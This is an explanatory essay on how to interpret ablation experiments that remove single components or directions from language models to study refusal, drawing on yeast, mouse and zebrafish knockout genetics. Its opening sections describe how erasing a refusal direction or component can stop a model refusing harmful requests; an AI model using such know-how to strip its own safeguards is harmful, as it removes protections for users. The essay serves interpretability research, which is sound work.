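# What single-component knockouts reveal about how redundantly language models encode refusal

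## Knockouts, refusal and three ways to read a single removal

A language model refuses when it declines to do what a request asks. Developers train chat models to refuse mainly so that they won't help with harmful requests, but models also refuse for other reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals into those about safety, those about things the model cannot do, those about requests too vague to answer, and mistaken refusals of harmless requests. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations happen inside a neural network, has mostly studied refusal of harmful requests. In one common experiment, researchers remove a single part of the model, give it harmful requests and count how many it still refuses.

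Removing one component sometimes cuts the refusal count to almost nothing and sometimes leaves it unchanged. A drop doesn't prove that refusal is located in the removed part, nor does an unchanged count prove that the part is uninvolved. Geneticists have inactivated genes one at a time for decades, and they know that a system full of spare parts can respond to one removal in exactly the same way as a system with none. These results therefore need careful interpretation when judging how redundantly a model encodes refusal, meaning how far its parts can stand in for one another.

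### Deciding whether a reply is a refusal

The simplest way to score refusal is to look for stock phrases. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Such lists rarely flag replies that aren't refusals, but they can miss many that are. For *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two people labelled 200 replies from 32 models by hand, agreeing with each other 90.5% of the time. A list of 31 phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly ones with indirect wording, although 93% of the replies it flagged were refusals. Overall, it classified 77.5% of the replies correctly. Joad and colleagues used a trained classifier, WildGuard, to label each reply as a refusal or as compliance, and added a manual check.

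A judge model is a second language model that reads the request and the reply and gives a verdict. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of unsafe requests, has its judge decide whether the reply directly resolves the request, ignoring any disclaimers. On the 200 hand-labelled replies, GPT-4o as a judge scored 94.0% and a model fine-tuned for the job scored 90.0%. Judges still need rules for in-between cases. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a reply made of caveats with no substance counts as a refusal, while a warning followed by the requested content counts as compliance. These rules are sensible, but others could draw the lines differently. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, names measurement as the study's main problem and notes that changing the judge's instructions can change its scores.

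Harmful-content classifiers detect whether the model's text is harmful, not whether the model refused. Arditi and colleagues reported a score from one such classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, alongside the phrase score. This kind of score is a decent stand-in for measuring refusal on harmful requests. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a Llama Guard model matched human labels of refusal on 86% of 50 replies and did clearly better than a phrase list. But the score misses refusals of harmless requests because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, a polite refusal is safe text and the classifier passes it.

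Automated scoring can mislead experimenters when an ablation breaks the model. If the replies become gibberish, an experimenter who searches them for stock apologies will find none and conclude that refusal is gone, while one who uses a harm classifier will conclude that the model is still safe. Reading some of the replies would quickly show that the model is broken.

### What there is to remove

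Current language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it. If $e^l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$, then, in a slightly simplified version of Winninger's notation,

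$$e^{l+1}=e^{l}+\mathrm{attn}_l(e^{l})+\mathrm{mlp}_l\big(e^{l}+\mathrm{attn}_l(e^{l})\big).$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, so it depends on their vectors too. It is a sum over several attention heads, each of which picks out certain earlier tokens and copies information from them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) term works on one position at a time. It consists of many neurons, each of which computes one number and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that number. Because all these contributions are added together, any one of them can easily be subtracted, but it is hard to predict what the later layers will do with the remainder.

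Researchers also remove directions, which are not parts of the architecture. A direction is a line in the space of residual-stream vectors along which a property such as "refuse" varies. If $r$ is a unit vector along that line, erasing the direction from a vector $x$ means replacing $x$ with $x-(x\cdot r)\,r$, which has no component along $r$. Dozens of heads and neurons might write along $r$, and erasing it everywhere removes part of the output of each one. This counts as a single removal only in the sense that the experimenter chose one direction.

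A feature is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's activity as a few active units out of many (16,384 per layer in the ones Joad and colleagues used on a Gemma model) and then rebuilds the activity from those units. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), explains that networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a given neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ideally, each autoencoder unit instead corresponds to something a person can name. To remove a feature, researchers set its unit to zero and put the rebuilt vector back into the model. Because the rebuilding is never perfect, the fair baseline is a rebuilt vector with no features removed.

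### Removing a part means writing something else in

A cell can lack a protein, but *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so every ablation has to substitute some value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the usual substitutes for $\mathcal{A}(x)$, the component's value on input $x$. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the average of $\mathcal{A}$ over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses $\mathcal{A}(x')$, the value on some other input $x'$.

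An output of zero is not necessarily neutral for later layers. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which a head adds 100 to the residual stream on every input. This constant carries no information about the input, but later layers have adapted to it, so zeroing the head could badly hurt the model. An experimenter would then conclude that the head is important. Sparse autoencoder features are the exception, because most of them are zero most of the time. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, accepts zero ablation for such units and considers it unprincipled elsewhere.

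Mean ablation handles the constant head correctly because it keeps the average and, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, removes only the variation around it. But the average may be a value the component never takes. Mueller repeats another of Nanda's examples, in which the joint activity of two neurons always lies on a circle and the mean is the circle's centre. The average also depends on which inputs are included. If a head gives the same strong signal on every harmful request, and the average is taken over harmful requests only, mean ablation leaves that signal in place.

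Resampling at least uses a value that the model really produces, which is the argument for it that *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports. But that value carries information about a different input, $x'$, instead of $x$. Li and Janson distinguish two effects of an ablation. It deletes what the component contributed about $x$, which is the only effect that measures how much the component matters. It may also "spoof" the later layers, which then process $x$ as if it were $x'$, or receive a mixture of signals unlike anything in training.

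They also measured how much of the damage is spoofing. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name, they searched for the constant that hurts performance least when it replaces a component. Any damage beyond what this constant causes must come from the replacement value. For the median component (an attention head or an MLP block), the damage under the best constant was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling, so most of the measured importance came from the replacement values.

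That is one task in one small model, and the choice of replacement value doesn't always matter so much. When *Through the Looking Glass* removed the parts that a prediction most depended on, zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven points of each other. The choice mattered far more when the paper kept those parts and replaced everything else. The prediction then survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. I wouldn't use such numbers to rank the methods in general. A safer conclusion is that any removal result should be reported with the replacement value used.

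### The comparison with genes

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for one protein. A knockout inactivates the gene completely. The experimenter then measures a phenotype, which is an observable trait such as how fast a yeast colony grows. Researchers can run almost the same experiment on a language model by disabling a component instead of a gene and measuring refusal instead of growth.

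*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes zeroing individual attention heads in small transformers, with more than 50,000 such ablations, as "loosely similar to a genetic 'knockout' experiment". The researchers wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to predict text better when more text precedes it. They suspected that it came from induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In small models with only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from these heads.

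They also acknowledged a limit to what this could prove. Their ablations measure the effect of losing one head while all the others stay in place, so where two heads do similar work, the importance of each "may be masked". For example, a footnote explains, an MLP layer might rely on two heads but function reasonably well with one. Conversely, removing a head with no meaningful role might shift the inputs to some neurons and break them.

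The analogy with gene knockouts is loose. An organism with a knocked-out gene has often developed without that gene from the start, and its other genes have had time to change their activity. In a typical ablation, researchers remove a component while the model runs and leave the model's weights fixed. Any compensation has to come from later layers in the same run, an effect called self-repair.

### Three circuits that fail in the same way

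Suppose a toy model adds up the signals from its components and refuses when the total exceeds 1. On harmful requests, component A contributes 0.8, and B and C contribute 0.45 each, for a total of 1.70. Removing A lowers the total to 0.90, so the model complies. Removing only B or only C lowers it to 1.25, so the model still refuses. Someone who tested the components one at a time would therefore attribute refusal to A alone. But removing B and C together lowers the total to 0.80, and the model complies. Together, B and C supply 0.90 of the 1.70, more than half of the signal.

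This is masking, in which other components also matter, but removing any one of them alone looks harmless because something else compensates. Here, B and C compensate for each other.

In a different model, A might contribute 1.70 and B and C nothing. This is localization, where the removed component carries most of the function. People usually mean this when they say they have "found" refusal.

In another model, B, C and several other components each detect one kind of harmful request (B might detect fraud, and C weapons). A detector that fires sends 1.70 to A, which passes it on. Only the detectors distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but their signals have no route except through A. This is a missing backup, because many components take part and the removed one, A, happens to have no substitute.

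| Removed | Masking | Localization | Missing backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.70, refuses | 1.70, refuses | 1.70, refuses |
| A | 0.90, complies | 0, complies | 0, complies |
| B alone | 1.25, refuses | 1.70, refuses | complies with fraud requests only |
| C alone | 1.25, refuses | 1.70, refuses | complies with weapons requests only |
| B and C | 0.80, complies | 1.70, refuses | complies with fraud and weapons requests only |

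The entry for A is "complies" in every column. If removing A eliminates refusal, that shows A is necessary in this model, on these prompts, but not which column the model belongs in. The entries for B and C differ between columns, though less reliably than the table suggests. If the test prompts contain no fraud requests, removing the fraud detector appears to have no effect on refusal. If two detectors fire on the same request, each can compensate for the other's removal, so the missing-backup circuit also contains masking. Real models may well be mixtures of this sort.

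*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the same problem with logic gates. Breaking either input to an AND gate breaks the output, because the gate needs both, while breaking one input to an OR gate does nothing, because the other is enough. The masking model refuses when it has A AND (B OR C), so removing one component at a time identifies A but misses B and C. A is necessary for refusal in this model, but A alone gives only 0.8, which is too little to produce refusal. This fits poorly with the claim that refusal "lives" in A.

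Even the row for A depends on how the experimenter removes A. Suppose A contributes 0.8 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, so its mean over an even mixture of the two is 0.4. Mean ablation in the masking model then gives 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, and the model keeps refusing. Zero ablation gives 0.9, and the model stops refusing. A lab using zero ablation would therefore report that A is crucial, while a lab using mean ablation would report that the same component in the same circuit is dispensable.

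### When a removal does nothing

Removing B has no effect in either the localization model, where B contributes nothing, or the masking model, where B and C together supply most of the signal. A removal that has no effect is therefore as ambiguous as one that has a large effect.

Mueller traces this to a familiar puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle breaks. Either rock alone would have broken it, so if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock caused the break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. The equivalent in a network is a backup component that contributes little or nothing until another component is removed. Ablating the main component can cause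 the backup to take over, while ablating only the backup has little or no effect.

As of 2024, researchers had found backups that step in within language models, but nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. Mueller thinks that parallel causes in a network will often just add up, so that removing any one of them has a measurable effect. The toy model works this way. Removing B lowers the total from 1.70 to 1.25, a drop of about a quarter, which is missed only if the result is recorded as yes or no. An experimenter who recorded a continuous quantity, such as the probability that the reply opens with a refusal, would have a good chance of detecting B's contribution. The chance is much lower if the signals saturate. Mueller describes two neurons that can each push a third almost to its ceiling, so that losing either one has little measurable effect even on a continuous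 scale.

Two less interesting explanations for a null result are also worth ruling out early. The replacement value may have restored the signal, as the mean did for A. The scoring method may also have missed a change in behaviour. If a model used to say "I cannot help with that" and now gives three paragraphs of caveats and no answer, a judge with the rules from *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* would score both replies as refusals. If neither explains the result, the next step is to remove components in combination, as yeast geneticists do with double knockouts. This is hard because there are so many combinations. A model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs, and the parts that compensate for one another may not come in pairs.

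## Yeast gene deletions: duplicate genes and double knockouts

Baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, has about 6,000 genes, and researchers have built a nearly complete collection of strains that each lack one of them. Each strain carries its own short DNA tag, so researchers can grow thousands of strains in one flask and count the tags at intervals to see which deletions slow growth. According to *Power provides protection*, a study of robustness in yeast, only about a fifth of the genes are essential, meaning the cell cannot grow without them. Two fifths of the deletions have no detectable effect under standard laboratory conditions.

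For each of these silent deletions, either the gene didn't matter for growth in the flask or something else compensated for its loss. The first candidates for compensation are paralogs, genes that arose by duplication of a single ancestral gene and may still share some functions.

### Duplicated genes and single-copy genes

If paralogs cover for each other, deleting a gene that has one should do less harm on average than deleting a gene that has none. *Evolution of Genetic Robustness* (Gu, 2023) describes a test of this prediction that Gu and five colleagues published in 2003. They used growth measurements for the deletion strains in five media, added the genes whose deletion is lethal, and excluded genes of unknown function. Fitness is a strain's growth relative to the pool average, so 1.0 is average growth and 0 is death. They classified a deletion as having a weak effect or no effect if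 fitness stayed above 0.95 in all five media.

| Effect of deleting the gene | 1,147 genes with a paralog | 1,275 single-copy genes |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| Weak or none | 64.3% | 39.5% |

Two other patterns also fit the idea of backup. The more closely a gene's sequence resembled that of its nearest paralog, the more often its deletion was harmless. And among the 98 pairs in which the two deletions differed in effect, deleting the more active copy did more damage in 72, as expected if that copy contributed more to their shared function.

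Duplicate genes explain roughly 23% of the silent deletions in the yeast sample. This estimate assumes that, without their copies, deletions of duplicated genes would be silent as often as deletions of single-copy genes, which is 39.5% of the time. The copies then account for the extra 24.8 percentage points, or about 284 of the 1,147 duplicated genes, compared with about 1,241 silent deletions in the whole sample. Gu gives the figure as 25% and treats it as a lower bound. Some "single-copy" genes may have a paralog too distant to recognise, and some silent deletions needed no compensation because the gene was not needed in those five media.

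Even with generous allowances, that leaves about 500 genes that have no known duplicate and whose deletion had little effect. The cell probably compensates for some of these deletions through alternative routes in its wider network, which biologists call distributed robustness. Searching a language model only for components that resemble the one removed could likewise miss other sources of redundancy.

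The comparison is also only a correlation, and *Backup without redundancy* (Ihmels, Collins and colleagues, 2007) lists two other possible explanations for it. Genes that matter less may be more likely to survive as duplicates. Or the two copies may have divided the ancestral gene's work, so that the cell needs each one in fewer conditions and neither covers for the other. Deleting both copies can distinguish these explanations from backup, which single deletions cannot do.

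### What two deletions should do together

Two harmful deletions will usually do more harm than one, even if the genes have nothing to do with each other, so a double knockout means little without an expectation to compare it with. Geneticists usually get the expectation by multiplying. If $W_x$ and $W_y$ are the fitnesses of the two single mutants and $W_{xy}$ is the fitness of the double mutant, the interaction between the genes, also called epistasis, is

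$$\varepsilon = W_{xy} - W_x W_y .$$

Suppose deleting $x$ lowers fitness to 0.9 and deleting $y$ lowers it to 0.8. If deleting $y$ lowers fitness by a fifth whether or not $x$ is present, the double mutant should have a fitness of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

If the double mutant's fitness is only 0.3, then $\varepsilon$ = 0.3 − 0.72 = −0.42, which is a negative interaction. Each gene was reducing the harm from losing the other, as happens when two genes work in parallel towards the same end.

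If the double mutant's fitness is 0.8, then $\varepsilon$ = 0.8 − 0.72 = +0.08, a positive interaction. The double mutant is no sicker than the sicker single mutant. The usual explanation is that both genes act in the same pathway, so once the loss of $y$ has blocked it, losing $x$ does no further damage.

Synthetic lethality is the extreme negative case, in which two deletions that a cell can survive separately kill it when combined. Components B and C of the masking circuit in the toy model behave like this. If refusal is scored as 1 and compliance as 0, removing either component alone leaves a score of 1, so the expected score for removing both is 1 × 1 = 1. The actual score is 0, so $\varepsilon$ = −1. In the localization circuit, removing both still gives 1, so $\varepsilon$ = 0. The multiplication rule is a convention, though, and measuring the trait on another scale can change the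 size of $\varepsilon$ or even its sign.

### A map of nearly every pair

In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) tested most of the roughly 18 million possible pairs of yeast genes. They used an automated method to cross a strain carrying one mutation with an array of strains carrying others, selected the offspring that inherited both mutations, and used the size of each colony as a measure of its fitness. A strain that lacks an essential gene can't grow, so for those genes they used versions that work poorly at a raised temperature, and grew the cells warm enough to weaken the gene but not kill the cells.

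They built more than 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 genes. The number exceeds 18 million because they tested some pairs more than once, using different mutant versions or swapping the two strains' roles. They found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones, so roughly one double mutant in forty was clearly sicker than expected from its two single mutants.

*Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions* (Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues, 2018) compares single and double gene deletions in yeast. About 1,000 genes are essential on their own, while about 10,000 pairs of nonessential genes are synthetic lethal, meaning that the cell survives the loss of either gene but not both.

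Those pairs are still hard to find by chance. Some 5,000 nonessential genes make about 12.5 million pairs, so fewer than one in a thousand is synthetic lethal. At the same rate, a language model with 1,000 attention heads would contain about 400 such pairs among its 499,500, although there is no particular reason to expect heads to match yeast. Ablating a few dozen random pairs of heads would probably miss all of them.

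The map helps somewhat with choosing pairs. Negative interactions tend to join genes with related functions, so a geneticist who knows roughly what a gene does can guess which genes might back it up. Positive interactions are less informative, because Costanzo and colleagues found that many of them reflect general disturbances, such as defects in cell division or protein turnover, and not a shared pathway. A score of +0.08 is therefore weaker evidence of a shared pathway than a score of −0.42 is of overlapping functions.

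Essential genes also had about five times as many interactions as nonessential ones. In yeast, genes whose deletion has a large effect tend to interact with many others, so a large effect from a single knockout may not mean that a function is localized to the deleted component.

### Deleting both copies

Ihmels and colleagues used interaction data of this kind to check whether duplicates compensate for each other's loss. Of the 1,136 genes in their data, 300 clearly had no paralog and 90 had exactly one. The pattern from 2003 reappeared. Deletion was silent for 67% of the duplicates and 47% of the single-copy genes, an excess of 17 silent duplicates. Exactly 17 of the silent duplicates had a strong negative interaction with their own paralog in the double mutants.

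The match is good evidence that backup accounts for the excess. But 59 of the duplicates were silent in total, so for the other 42 the paralog provided no detectable backup. Anyone who assumed that a silent duplicate's paralog was its backup would have been wrong about 71% of the time.

*Exposing the fitness contribution of duplicated genes* (2008) suggests a larger role for overlap. It describes growth competitions between single and double mutants of metabolic genes left over from an ancient duplication of yeast's whole genome. The overlap between these paralogs was enough to explain why individual genes looked dispensable. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since Ihmels and colleagues studied different genes (those concerned with chromosomes and with the endoplasmic reticulum, a compartment where cells make proteins). Precise competitions can also reveal interactions that colony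 sizes miss.

Li, Yuan and Zhang (2010) used a larger dataset in *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast*. They found negative interactions in 105 of 266 pairs from the whole-genome duplication (39.5%) and 42 of 228 pairs from smaller duplications (18.4%), compared with only about 7% of random gene pairs. The interactions between duplicates were also stronger, with average scores of −0.42 for whole-genome pairs and −0.33 for pairs from smaller duplications, compared with −0.07 for random pairs. Having a common ancestor therefore makes backup much more likely, but most duplicate pairs still show none.

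Even paralogs that covered for each other did so only partially. Ihmels and colleagues found that these duplicates had about as many negative interactions with other genes as non-covering duplicates did, and that their deletions also slowed growth in a wider range of environments. If one paralog could fully replace the other, a cell missing one copy would function normally, and deleting an unrelated third gene would do no unusual harm. Instead, a paralog could keep the cell growing in rich medium but fail when the cell was under strain. The paper's title, *Backup without redundancy*, refers to this partial compensation.

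Li and colleagues objected that functional overlap does predict backup. They scored each pair by how similar the two genes' closest-matching known functions were, added measures of sequence and activity, and trained a classifier to identify the pairs with backup. It reached an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. I think the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because two genes can share one specific function, and back each other up in it, while differing in everything else they do. A backup for refusal might be similarly narrow. If it kept a model refusing blunt requests for weapons instructions but not subtler ones, a test with blunt requests would overstate the redundancy.

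### Removing three genes

Pairs are not always enough. If three genes can each do a job alone, every single and double deletion among them will look harmless. Kuzmin and colleagues therefore extended the formula to triple mutants. The three-way interaction is whatever remains after subtracting the product of the single fitnesses and the contribution of each pair:

$$\tau_{xyz} = W_{xyz} - W_xW_yW_z - \varepsilon_{xy}W_z - \varepsilon_{xz}W_y - \varepsilon_{yz}W_x .$$

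The earlier pair of genes had single-mutant fitnesses of 0.9 and 0.8 and an interaction of −0.42. If a third gene $z$ has no effect on fitness when deleted alone ($W_z$ = 1) and interacts with neither of them, the expected fitness of the triple mutant is 0.72 − 0.42 = 0.30, the same as for the double mutant. If the triple mutant's fitness is instead 0.10, then $\tau$ = −0.20. The gene $z$ was helping to compensate for the loss of the other two, which could not be detected from its single deletion or its pairwise tests.

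In their 2018 survey, Kuzmin and colleagues chose mostly single-copy genes, built about 196,000 triple mutants and found 3,196 negative three-way interactions. After checking some of the results in detail, they estimated that the method misses about 40% of real interactions and that about 20% of its hits are false. About a third of the three-way interactions involved connections that the two-gene tests had not shown. The three-way interactions were weaker on average than those between two genes. But there are about 2,000 times as many possible triples as pairs, and the whole genome is estimated to have about 100 times as many three-way interactions as two-way ones.

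A second study, *Exploring whole-genome duplicate gene retention with complex genetic interaction analysis* (Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues, 2020), applied the method to 240 of the 551 duplicate pairs that survive from yeast's whole-genome duplication about 100 million years ago. The researchers crossed strains lacking one copy, the other copy or both with mutants in about 1,200 other genes. If the two copies have diverged in function, each should show its own interactions with other genes when deleted alone. If they still do the same job, deleting one should reveal few interactions, and most should appear only when both are deleted. The fraction of a pair's negative interactions that require both deletions therefore measures how much the copies' functions overlap.

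The fractions for the 161 pairs with enough interactions to measure fell into two groups, with 114 pairs below 0.4 and 47 higher. *MRS3* and *MRS4*, which both encode carriers that bring iron into mitochondria, had a fraction of about 0.85. *SKI7* and *HBS1* had a low fraction. Both help the cell deal with stalled ribosomes (the machines that build proteins), but they respond to different kinds of stall.

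The sample of 240 pairs probably understates the overlap between duplicates, because the method requires a living double mutant. This excludes pairs whose joint deletion kills the cell, which are the clearest cases of one gene backing up another.

Nobody can test every triple of gene deletions, let alone every larger set, so Gu suggests sampling. If deleting a random single-copy gene has no effect with probability $q$, and genes act independently, then deleting a random set of $k$ genes should have no effect with probability $q^k$. An experimenter could delete 500 to 1,000 random sets of each size and plot how often the deletions have no effect. If cells tolerated deletions well up to some number and then abruptly failed to, that would suggest buffering spread across the network. The same experiment would be far easier with attention heads than with genes.

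### Deletions that are silent only in the laboratory

About 80% of yeast gene deletions have no obvious effect on cells grown in rich medium at a comfortable temperature. But when researchers grew the deletion strains under many chemical and environmental stresses, in 1,144 separate assays, they found a measurable growth effect for 97% of deletions. Many genes had seemed dispensable largely because they were tested in rich medium. The 97% figure counts an effect in any condition, so it doesn't show that most genes matter much or often.

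This provides a third explanation for a silent deletion, besides an idle gene and a hidden backup. The gene may be needed only under conditions that the experiment didn't test. This explanation also applies to the 2003 comparison, which used only five media. In a refusal experiment, the set of test prompts corresponds to the growth medium, and the toy model's fraud detector seemed idle for the same reason when no prompt was about fraud. The experimenter has to change the prompts to find such a role, because removing more components or using a more sensitive score won't reveal it.

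### Duplicates that fail together

Some paralogs make the cell more fragile. Many proteins work only when bound to a partner, and for some duplicates the partner is the other copy. *Paralog dependency indirectly affects the robustness of human cells* (Dandage and Landry, 2019) reviews the yeast evidence. In one study, deleting one gene lowered the amount of its paralog's protein in six of 29 pairs. In another, about 20 of more than 50 pairs showed dependency, meaning that one protein lost some or all of its binding partners when the other was missing.

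Deleting either gene in such a pair disables both proteins. Suppose that each single deletion lowers fitness to 0.6. Deleting both genes also gives 0.6, while the expectation is 0.36, so $\varepsilon$ = +0.24. The positive sign is evidence against the two genes being spares for each other, which their similarity might lead an experimenter to expect. Because both proteins fail, the damage from a single removal can exceed what the removed part did by itself. Similarly, if a later head in a language model depends on an earlier head's output, ablating the earlier head could disrupt both, and the measured effect would then include both heads' contributions.

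Dandage and Landry looked for the consequences in human cells and found that paralogs that bind each other were indeed less protective than other paralogs. But these pairs also tend to be highly active and have many other binding partners, which explained much of the difference, so the binding itself may be only part of the cause.

### The mouse puzzle

In 2007 two teams compared duplicated and single-copy genes in mice and did not find the yeast pattern. Su, Wang and Gu repeated the comparison with newer data in *Effect of Duplicate Genes on Mouse Genetic Robustness* (2014), counting a gene as essential if mice without it died early or were infertile. They found that 44.8% of single-copy genes and 46.3% of duplicates were essential, which is no real difference.

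One of the 2007 teams concluded that duplicates contribute almost nothing to robustness in mice. The other proposed that duplicates do provide backup, but that mouse genes with duplicates are more important to begin with, so the two effects cancel. Su and colleagues added another explanation, which was bias in the choice of genes to knock out. Individual laboratories had made most of the knockouts, and researchers who spend months on a knockout mouse want to see an effect, so they seem to have avoided genes with a recent, nearly identical copy. Duplicates less than 100 million years old made up 19.6% of the duplicates dated across the genome but only 1.4% of those in the knockout data.

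Age matters because copies drift apart. Su and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Let $g$ be the probability that the rest of the network covers for a gene, and let a paralog's ability to cover decay at rate $\lambda$ with the time $t$ since duplication. A duplicated gene is essential only if both kinds of cover fail:

$$P_E = (1-g)\,(1-e^{-\lambda t}).$$

The probability is zero just after duplication and rises over time towards $1-g$, the level for a single-copy gene. The share of essential genes in the mouse data also rises with the age of the duplication. It was about 23% for genes duplicated since the mammals diversified, though this group is small, and about 39% for all those duplicated since the ancestors of mice and zebrafish separated. For duplicates older than 700 million years it was 54%, higher than for single-copy genes. The model can produce this result only if the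 network covers for these old duplicates less well than for single-copy genes.

Correcting for the missing young duplicates lowers the estimated share of essential genes among all duplicates to 41.7%. This is still not significantly below the 44.8% for single-copy genes under the stricter definition that Su and colleagues used in 2014. Sampling bias therefore explains only part of the puzzle. Averaging over all duplicates hid two opposite effects, and the proposal that old duplicates are unusually important remains plausible.

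Ablation studies can have the same bias. If researchers rank heads by how much removing each one changes the output, and then study only the top-ranked heads, they have selected the heads least likely to have a working backup.

### Human cells and cancer

Results in humans are closer to those in yeast. Hsiao and Vitkup (2008), in *Role of Duplicate Genes in Robustness against Deleterious Human Mutations*, found that genes with a paralog at least 90% identical in sequence are about a third as likely to carry known disease mutations as genes with only remote paralogs. Dandage and Landry compared the effects of gene loss in 455 human cell lines, nearly all from cancers. In every line, inactivating a gene with a paralog harmed growth less, on average, than inactivating a single-copy gene.

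Several groups have since run double-knockout screens on paralogs in cancer cells. *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss* (Venkatesh, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that cells often tolerate losing either paralog but die when they lose both. Such pairs are called synthetic lethal, and they interest cancer researchers because tumours frequently lose genes. If a tumour has lost one member of a pair, a drug against the other could kill the tumour and spare healthy cells, which still have both. The genes *VPS4A* and *VPS4B*, which help cells reshape their membranes, are one such pair.

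Venkatesh and colleagues also measured the surviving paralog's protein after knocking out one gene in each of 46 pairs in a human cell line. The protein became more abundant in 14 cases and less abundant in 3. The researchers had favoured pairs that seemed likely to compensate, so these numbers don't show how common compensation is. In data from 930 tumours, where they did not select pairs this way, losing one copy of a gene was associated with more of a paralog's protein in 12% of 5,128 comparisons and less in 10%, so decreases were nearly as common as increases that could compensate for the loss.

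## Zebrafish mutants and fly Hsp90: compensation and canalization

Researchers can study what a gene does by deleting it or by blocking its messenger RNA, the copy that cells read to build a protein. Blocking the RNA is called a knockdown. It leaves the gene intact and usually lowers the amount of protein without eliminating it. Zebrafish researchers long relied on morpholinos, short synthetic molecules that bind to one gene's RNA and stop the cell from translating or processing it. They inject a morpholino into the embryo at the one-cell stage. The treated fish is called a morphant, while a fish with a damaged gene is called a mutant.

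Mutants often fare better than morphants, even though they usually have less of the protein. In *Reverse genetic screening reveals poor correlation between morpholino-induced and mutant phenotypes* (2015), Kok, Shin and colleagues mutated more than 20 zebrafish genes and found that few of the mutations disturbed embryonic development. For ten of the genes, the mutants lacked defects that earlier studies had reported in morphants. The researchers also compared published morphant defects with the mutants in a large public collection, and about 80% of the defects did not appear in the mutants.

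### Harm from the knockdown or compensation in the mutant

One explanation is that the morpholinos did damage unrelated to their targets. Law and Sargent (2014), in *The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish*, came to this conclusion about their own earlier work. They had reported defects in *pak4* morphants, and in a rescue test, adding the gene's RNA back had repaired those defects. When they later inactivated the gene itself, the fish were normal and fertile. They ruled out a second copy of the gene and several ways the damaged gene might still work.

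The rival explanation is that mutants compensate for the missing gene and morphants do not. A healthy mutant is consistent with both explanations. Stainier, Raz and colleagues (2017), in *Guidelines for morpholino use in zebrafish*, add two simpler possibilities. The egg may contain normal RNA from the mother, which a morpholino blocks but a mutation in the embryo does not affect, or the mutation may have only weakened the gene. Kok and colleagues thought neither was likely for their mutants.

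To distinguish between the two main accounts, Stainier and colleagues recommend injecting the morpholino into mutants that completely lack the gene's function. The morpholino then has no working target, so any additional defect must be an off-target effect. If the same dose damages normal embryos but not the mutants, the damage must come from losing the target protein. The mutants also lack that protein but are healthy, which suggests that something in them compensates for its loss.

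### The *egfl7* experiments

Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues ran this test on *egfl7* in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (2015). Blood-vessel cells release the gene's protein into the material around them. Morphants have severe vessel defects. The researchers deleted four DNA letters, which garbled the rest of the gene's instructions and left almost no protein. Fewer than 5% of the mutants had brain haemorrhages. The mutants otherwise developed normally and became fertile adults.

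The team then crossed fish that each had one damaged copy of the gene and injected the offspring with 1 nanogram of morpholino. A quarter of the offspring should be mutants, so if the morpholino affected mutants and their siblings equally, about 8 of the 32 embryos with vessel defects should have been mutants, but only 3 were. At half the dose, 1 of 42 affected embryos was a mutant, compared with 8 of the 10 embryos that looked normal. Most of the damage at these doses therefore depended on the morpholino blocking a working *egfl7* gene.

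The morpholino also caused off-target harm, depending on the dose. It switched on p53, a stress-response gene whose activity is a common warning sign of such harm, at 2 or 4 nanograms but not at 1. CRISPR interference, a second kind of knockdown that blocks the copying of a gene into RNA without cutting the DNA, provided an independent check. It lowered *egfl7* RNA by about 60% and also caused vessel defects.

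To find what was protecting the mutants, the researchers measured more than 6,000 proteins. Only one, Emilin3a, differed significantly from normal embryos. It was more than five times as abundant in mutants but not significantly raised in morphants. RNA from two related genes was also higher in the mutants, but not after either kind of knockdown. Emilins share an important section with Egfl7, and injecting Emilin RNA along with the morpholino prevented circulation defects in a significant proportion of embryos.

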